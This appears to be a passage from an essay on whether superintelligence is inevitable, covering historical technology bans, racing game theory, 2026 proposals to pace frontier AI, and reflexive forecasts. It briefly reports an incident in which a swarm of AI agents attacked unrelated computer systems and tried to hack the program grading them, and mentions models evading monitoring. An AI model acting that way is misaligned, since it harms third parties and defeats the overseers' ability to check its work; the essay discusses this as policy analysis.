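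In the early 1970s American officials expected the United States to have about a thousand nuclear reactors by 2000. It had 104 that year. Costs rose steeply, demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened opposition. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. *On Inevitability* cites nuclear power as a valuable technology that societies abandoned out of excessive caution and calls it "effectively illegal everywhere", which is an exaggeration. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, China is building dozens, and world nuclear output in 2024 slightly exceeded its earlier peak. That year Microsoft agreed to buy the power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart.

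*Heritable gene editing.* In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos. The only other confirmed birth is a third child from He's experiment. This restraint is impressive given how cheap the tools are, but few parents need the procedure because screening embryos prevents most of the same diseases. In 2025 start-ups began raising money for research on heritable editing, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman had backed one of them.

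| Technology | Military value | Cost | Capable actors | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Billions of dollars | Dozens of states | Fairly easy, through special materials and plants |
| Supersonic airliners | Low | Billions of dollars | A few companies and governments | Very easy |
| Nuclear power | Low in itself | Billions per reactor | Dozens of states | Easy |
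| Heritable gene editing | Low | Low | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard until somebody talks |
| Frontier AI | High | Billions per developer | A few companies, with others close behind | Data centers are visible, but their computations are not |

The technologies that people gave up almost completely had little military value, and few people badly wanted them. That supports Dafoe's theory more than it undermines it. Frontier AI has military value, and commercial demand for it is enormous, so Concorde and gene-edited babies are poor precedents for stopping it.

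Nuclear weapons are the closest match, and the only one of the four where restraint held despite a strong military incentive. But AI differs from them in ways that make it harder to control. Enriched uranium has few uses, while the chips that train a dangerous model also serve ordinary customers. A model is also a file that a thief can copy. And nuclear controls try to prevent the spread of a weapon that already exists, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent the first one. Governments have occasionally banned weapons, such as blinding lasers, before anyone used them in battle, but armies showed little interest in those weapons.

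Sandberg concludes from a larger set of cases that bans can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, if few people want it, or if there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, as the US government found when it tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Frontier AI needs that kind of infrastructure, but many people want it. It partly meets the enforcement condition because few companies make advanced chips. Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective, and adds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves, since scientists and companies usually want to stay within the law.

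### "If we do not build it, others will"

Vinge relied on this argument in 1993, and AI companies rely on it now. It combines a prediction about rivals with an assumption about what each side would gain.

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to build superintelligence. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets x points and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other rival holds back, building yields px + (1 − p) points on average and holding back yields 3p.

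If x is 4, building is better whatever p is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides build and both end up worse off than if neither had. But if the winner also runs a serious risk of losing control, so that x is 2, holding back is better whenever p is above one half. Each side then needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back, which inspections could provide. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, nobody would gain by building it.

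Borretti takes roughly that last view, arguing that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can people in China. This is a reasonable reply, but it works only if the two governments reach that conclusion at about the same time. If one puts the risk of losing control at 50 percent and the other at 2 percent, they face different incentives.

The argument has a mixed record. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had decided against an all-out effort by 1942. This became clear late in 1944, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because of it.

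The fear that a rival would build the weapon anyway was correct for the hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers recommended in 1949 that the United States not develop it, but Soviet physicists were already working on one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States also renounced germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its program, which the treaty had no inspections to detect. Yet the United States lost little by its decision, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. So a country may be right not to build a weapon even when a rival may well build it.

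The argument from competition also depends on who the competitors are. Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" and thinks it would have been much easier to argue in the 1960s that nuclear weapons were bound to spread. Even North Korea has built a bomb, but only the United States and China are in the race for frontier AI, and the same small group of specialists moves between the leading companies.

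That was a strong point in 2026, but it will get weaker. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. Patel and Han estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 13 months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million in about three and a half years and $1 million in about eleven, even if chips got no cheaper. Their figure comes from small models, and progress would slow if the leading companies stopped developing and publishing new methods. But copying a result is easier than producing a new one, and a limit on today's few frontier developers would have to cover many more people within a decade. The concentration of AI makes a delay of several years look feasible but offers much less support for a permanent ban.

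### Scenarios without opposition

Forecasters can assume determinism without defending it. Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* of two well-known accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more functions. He argues that in both accounts every feedback loop makes matters worse and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict instead, with movements for and against AI and large differences between countries, so the path may branch or even reverse.

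Some takeoff forecasts have the same gap, although Jedlička does not set out to criticize them. He cites a model in which AI reaches a singularity by improving itself, on the assumption of "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. *AI 2027* does better, since the leading company slows down in one of its endings.

He borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to a door. People choose whether to open it by inventing something, and then whether to walk through. Determinists can accept this image and ask what happens when the people who stay outside have to compete with those who went in. Jedlička is right that a detailed story without opposition is unlikely to come true as written. But many paths can lead to the same outcome, so adding branches to a scenario doesn't by itself make the outcome less likely. Opposition in one country may only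 move the work to another, unless the opposition spreads to the main rivals.

### What competition can and can't fix in advance

Dafoe's argument comes closest of the determinist arguments to a law in Popper's sense. He argues that the use of a technology will spread whenever it gives its users a real advantage, independent rivals are competing, and nobody can enforce restraint. Heilbroner's claim that technologies develop in a fixed order is harder to test. He pointed to a roughly parallel growth of science in Greece, China, the Arab world and modern Europe, but those cultures learned from one another.

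None of these arguments requires knowing what a future discovery will be, so Popper's argument about knowledge does not apply to them. Applying them to superintelligence, though, requires assuming that it is possible and that building it would benefit whoever did so. The second assumption is the weaker one, because people who fear a takeoff usually doubt that the builders would stay in control.

The arguments have also had little proper testing. Kennedy's figures are roughly what we would expect if every state that could gain from the bomb built one, and they were about double the actual number. That counts against a crude version of the theory, but Dafoe could reply that the superpowers changed the incentives by protecting their allies and punishing others. A fair test could start with Maas's list, but it would need a large sample of technologies, including ones that never got far enough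 to become famous, and would score their military and economic value before looking at what happened to them.

Determinists leave more room for people's choices than Kurzweil does with his curves. They accept that any company or country may stop, but deny that this would change the result. That is plausible while rivals can't see what the others are doing, but much less plausible if the few governments and companies that can build frontier AI made an agreement, because the agreement would change how they compete.

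## The 2026 proposals to slow AI, and forecasts that change their own outcome

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading companies were publicly discussing such an agreement, an idea their employees had raised first. On July 28, more than 1,290 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. In the one-sentence letter, quoted by SmarterX, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say when anyone should use those tools.

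### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei signed the letter, although in January he had called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow AI. By September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow down, for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

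He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
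3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

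This is a good argument about alignment research, but governments could have used the time to figure out how to verify what happens inside a data center. That research doesn't require a dangerous model. Three years later, the July letter asked for help with tools for this kind of verification.

### Who should set the pace

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably within days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft did too, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax.

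The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race between companies was dangerous and wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable. But he objected to letting the industry design its own regulation. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he thought all of Amodei's proposals benefited it.

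Karpf's best point is that the evaluators may not be independent of the company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's funders pay them as much as its employees, they depend on the company in another way. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse in 2001. METR's November assessment gives his worry some support, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in it.

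He is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Even the September essay called on governments to make other companies admit evaluators, and the sequel goes much further. But asking for a law doesn't remove a conflict of interest, particularly if the person asking also proposes what the law should require.

### A speed limit measured in loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss on November 22, he proposed that developers use this measure to set common limits. They would commit not to go beyond a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

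A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it still works when training becomes more efficient. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, a limit on computing power would allow them to train a much better one. But Pachocki didn't say what the limit on loss should be, and colleagues at OpenAI soon said that he wasn't making a specific proposal.

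Davidmanheim pointed out that differences between tokenizers would distort a shared limit. Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word, so their loss per token is lower, and they would seem closer to the limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this if everyone also uses the same test text.

The objections that Kaplan published on December 4 are harder to address. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes them with his figures. Because the loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a limit on it could stop the weaker of two models first. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, against 149 for o3. Developers could also easily evade a limit by changing the training to worsen the loss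 without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If this applied to the leading companies, two years of progress would take nearly four under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly to them, and considers this the most a cap could achieve, because companies that could no longer improve their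 base models would spend more on everything else.

Progress could also build up unseen. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and that a rival who stole them could suddenly end the slowdown. The best model's capability would jump when somebody lifted or broke the limit, much as OpenAI's loss may have done when the company worked through its backlog. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, which also slow the search for better methods.

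Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure and add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems right, although in November METR and Anthropic found the last of these very hard to measure.

### November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, one of three announcements made on the same day, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and societies do, and rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. The law would let a government block training runs inside a company as well as releases. Parekh reports that Amodei would rather block models whose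 safeguards lag behind their capabilities than cap computing power, because blocking them rewards companies for making models safer.

The speed limit is a waiting period before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days.

A fixed wait after each new model has more effect the faster AI improves. Suppose that each model helps to build the next, that the first takes 180 days, and that every later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Without a wait, infinitely many models would fit into 1,800 days. A wait of 14 days after each model reduces that to 18 models, a wait of 60 days to ten, and a wait of 90 days to eight. The number becomes finite because no generation can take less time than the wait. In practice the rule would delay progress less, since a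 company can keep using its older models during the wait. The company could also train many models that are each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them was significantly more capable.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Altman had called the AI revolution unstoppable five years earlier. The 2026 essay, as Parekh notes, does not specify a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement.

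The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on one principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he warned of a "dangerous tipping point". He also read the committee a more cautious letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which cites evidence that AI is accelerating AI development but calls it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Governments can agree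 to human control more easily than to a limit on loss, partly because nobody has said how to measure human control.

The table separates what companies and governments had done by early December from what they had only proposed.

| Measure | Who | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic | Begun |
| 14-day wait before a new model does capabilities research | Anthropic | Adopted, voluntary |
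| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model | Anthropic | Under way, voluntary |
| Pause in training the most capable models | OpenAI | Done in September, disclosed in November |
| Publication of pretraining loss | OpenAI, Anthropic | Done |
| Common limits based on loss | OpenAI | Proposed, without a number |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei | Proposed |
| Government power to block training runs | Amodei | Proposed |
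| Manchester Compact | UK government | Proposed for 2027 |

Everything that anyone has done so far is voluntary, and Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### Would rivals comply?

Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would then build it first. According to Parekh, he thinks the American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay is therefore a real sacrifice for one company.

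These figures also create a problem for his plan. He hopes for an extra year or two, but the American lead is at most about one year. Democracies could slow down together for a few months without falling behind, but gaining two years would require slowing China too, through an agreement or through export controls on chips. A treaty would need inspectors who can count chips and check how they are used, since neither government would trust the other. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which would not limit AI development in either country.

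Skeptics are right that no binding agreement exists and that past restraint mostly involved technologies with less military value. But their doubts are also forecasts of what people will choose, and people who hear them can choose differently.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

Forecasts that influence the events they predict, whether by helping to bring them about or to prevent them, are called reflexive. Popper called this influence the Oedipus effect, after the Greek legend in which an oracle told a king that his son would kill him. The king had the baby abandoned, so Oedipus grew up without knowing his father and killed him in a quarrel on the road.

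In 1948, Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. The chip industry's roadmaps worked in a similar way, although nobody could call the belief behind them false.

Fisher and Severini see the same danger in AI. They argue that belief in transformative AI pressures competitors to build it first, which makes adopting the belief self-reinforcing. They would add this "competition explosion" to singularity theories as a mechanism separate from the intelligence explosion. The title *Making AI Inevitable* suggests where the argument leads: AGI could become inevitable because enough competitors believe that it is. However, while depositors can break a bank just by believing it will fail,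 investors who believe in AGI can only pay for attempts to build it, and their money would be wasted if AGI were impossible.

Amodei's warning about the botnet, by contrast, is meant to help prevent what it predicts. If no botnet has taken over the internet by the end of 2027, he may have been wrong, or people may have acted on his warning. This makes such forecasts hard to score, though it helps if the forecaster states beforehand what they expect to happen if people respond and if they don't.

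### A forecast that survives the reaction

People react to public forecasts, and their reactions can make a forecast wrong. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that this reflexivity doesn't rule out accurate public forecasts.

Let p be the published probability that superintelligence will exist by a given date, and let R(p) be the actual probability once people have heard the forecast and reacted. Suppose R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the actual probability jump. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. R(p) must therefore equal p for at least one value of p. A forecaster who publishes that value will still be right after people react.

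If people restrain themselves when they hear that superintelligence is likely, R(p) might be, for example, 0.6 − 0.4p, which equals p when p = 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. If they race instead, R(p) might be 0.2 + 0.7p, which equals p when p = 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

| Published forecast | Actual chance if people restrain themselves | Actual chance if people race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 52% | 34% |
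| 43% | **43%** | 50% |
| 67% | 33% | **67%** |
| 100% | 20% | 90% |

The bottom row is the claim that superintelligence is certain by that date. This claim is wrong under both rules, even though it helps to bring superintelligence about under the race rule. It would be correct only if R(1) equaled 1, meaning that nothing people did after coming to believe it would lower the probability. Calling superintelligence unstoppable is a stronger claim, that R(p) is close to 1 whatever anyone publishes or does. That is an assumption about human behavior, and we can't establish it from trend lines.

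The race rule also shows how a forecast can be accurate even when the outcome isn't fixed. The forecast of 67 percent is correct, but the chance would have been 20 percent if everyone had expected nothing to happen. The other 47 percentage points come from choices people made because of the forecast.

More than one forecast can be correct once published. Suppose belief has little effect until about half the competitors are persuaded, and then a large one, as in R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³). Forecasts of about 15, 50 and 85 percent are then all correct once published. The 50 percent forecast is unstable, because a forecast slightly above or below it leads to a chance even further from 50 percent. This is perhaps the most realistic version of Fisher and Severini's worry. It supports their view that belief could make AGI likely, but a different shared belief in the same world would make it unlikely.

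The theorem does not apply if R jumps. If a government promised to ban large training runs as soon as the official forecast reached 50 percent, R might drop there from 0.8 to 0.1. No forecast would then be correct, because any forecast below 50 percent would be too low and any forecast of 50 percent or more would be too high. Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a correct forecast exists, and a forecaster has to know R to find it. In 2026 nobody could be sure whether R sloped up or down. Warnings about recursive self-improvement led Anthropic to delay its next model, but investors and rival governments who expect recursive self-improvement have a reason to spend more.

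### Choices as the variable

The five questions apply a little differently here, because the proposals are meant to change a trend instead of extending it. Amodei's alarm rests on a few months of faster progress, but his case for acting on it is conditional: the risk will fall if developers slow down and use the time well. The conditions are fairly explicit. Rivals must also slow down, outsiders must be able to check, and alignment research must produce results in the time gained.

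Predicting when that last condition will be met requires knowing what researchers will discover, so Popper's argument applies to advocates of a slowdown as well as to those who think a takeoff is inevitable. Nobody knows whether researchers can find a successor to today's monitors in two years, or at all. If they can't, a limit that lasts until they do will become a permanent ban unless developers abandon it. The idea also hasn't passed an out-of-sample test, because the companies have never held to a common limit. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very small trial of one part of the idea.

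Amodei is less consistent about choice than his remark about dice suggests. He treats the risk as something people can change but a pause as infeasible, and the latter is a prediction about what China and his competitors will choose. That prediction may well be correct, but in January he made a similar one about substantially slowing AI, and by November he was trying to prove it wrong.
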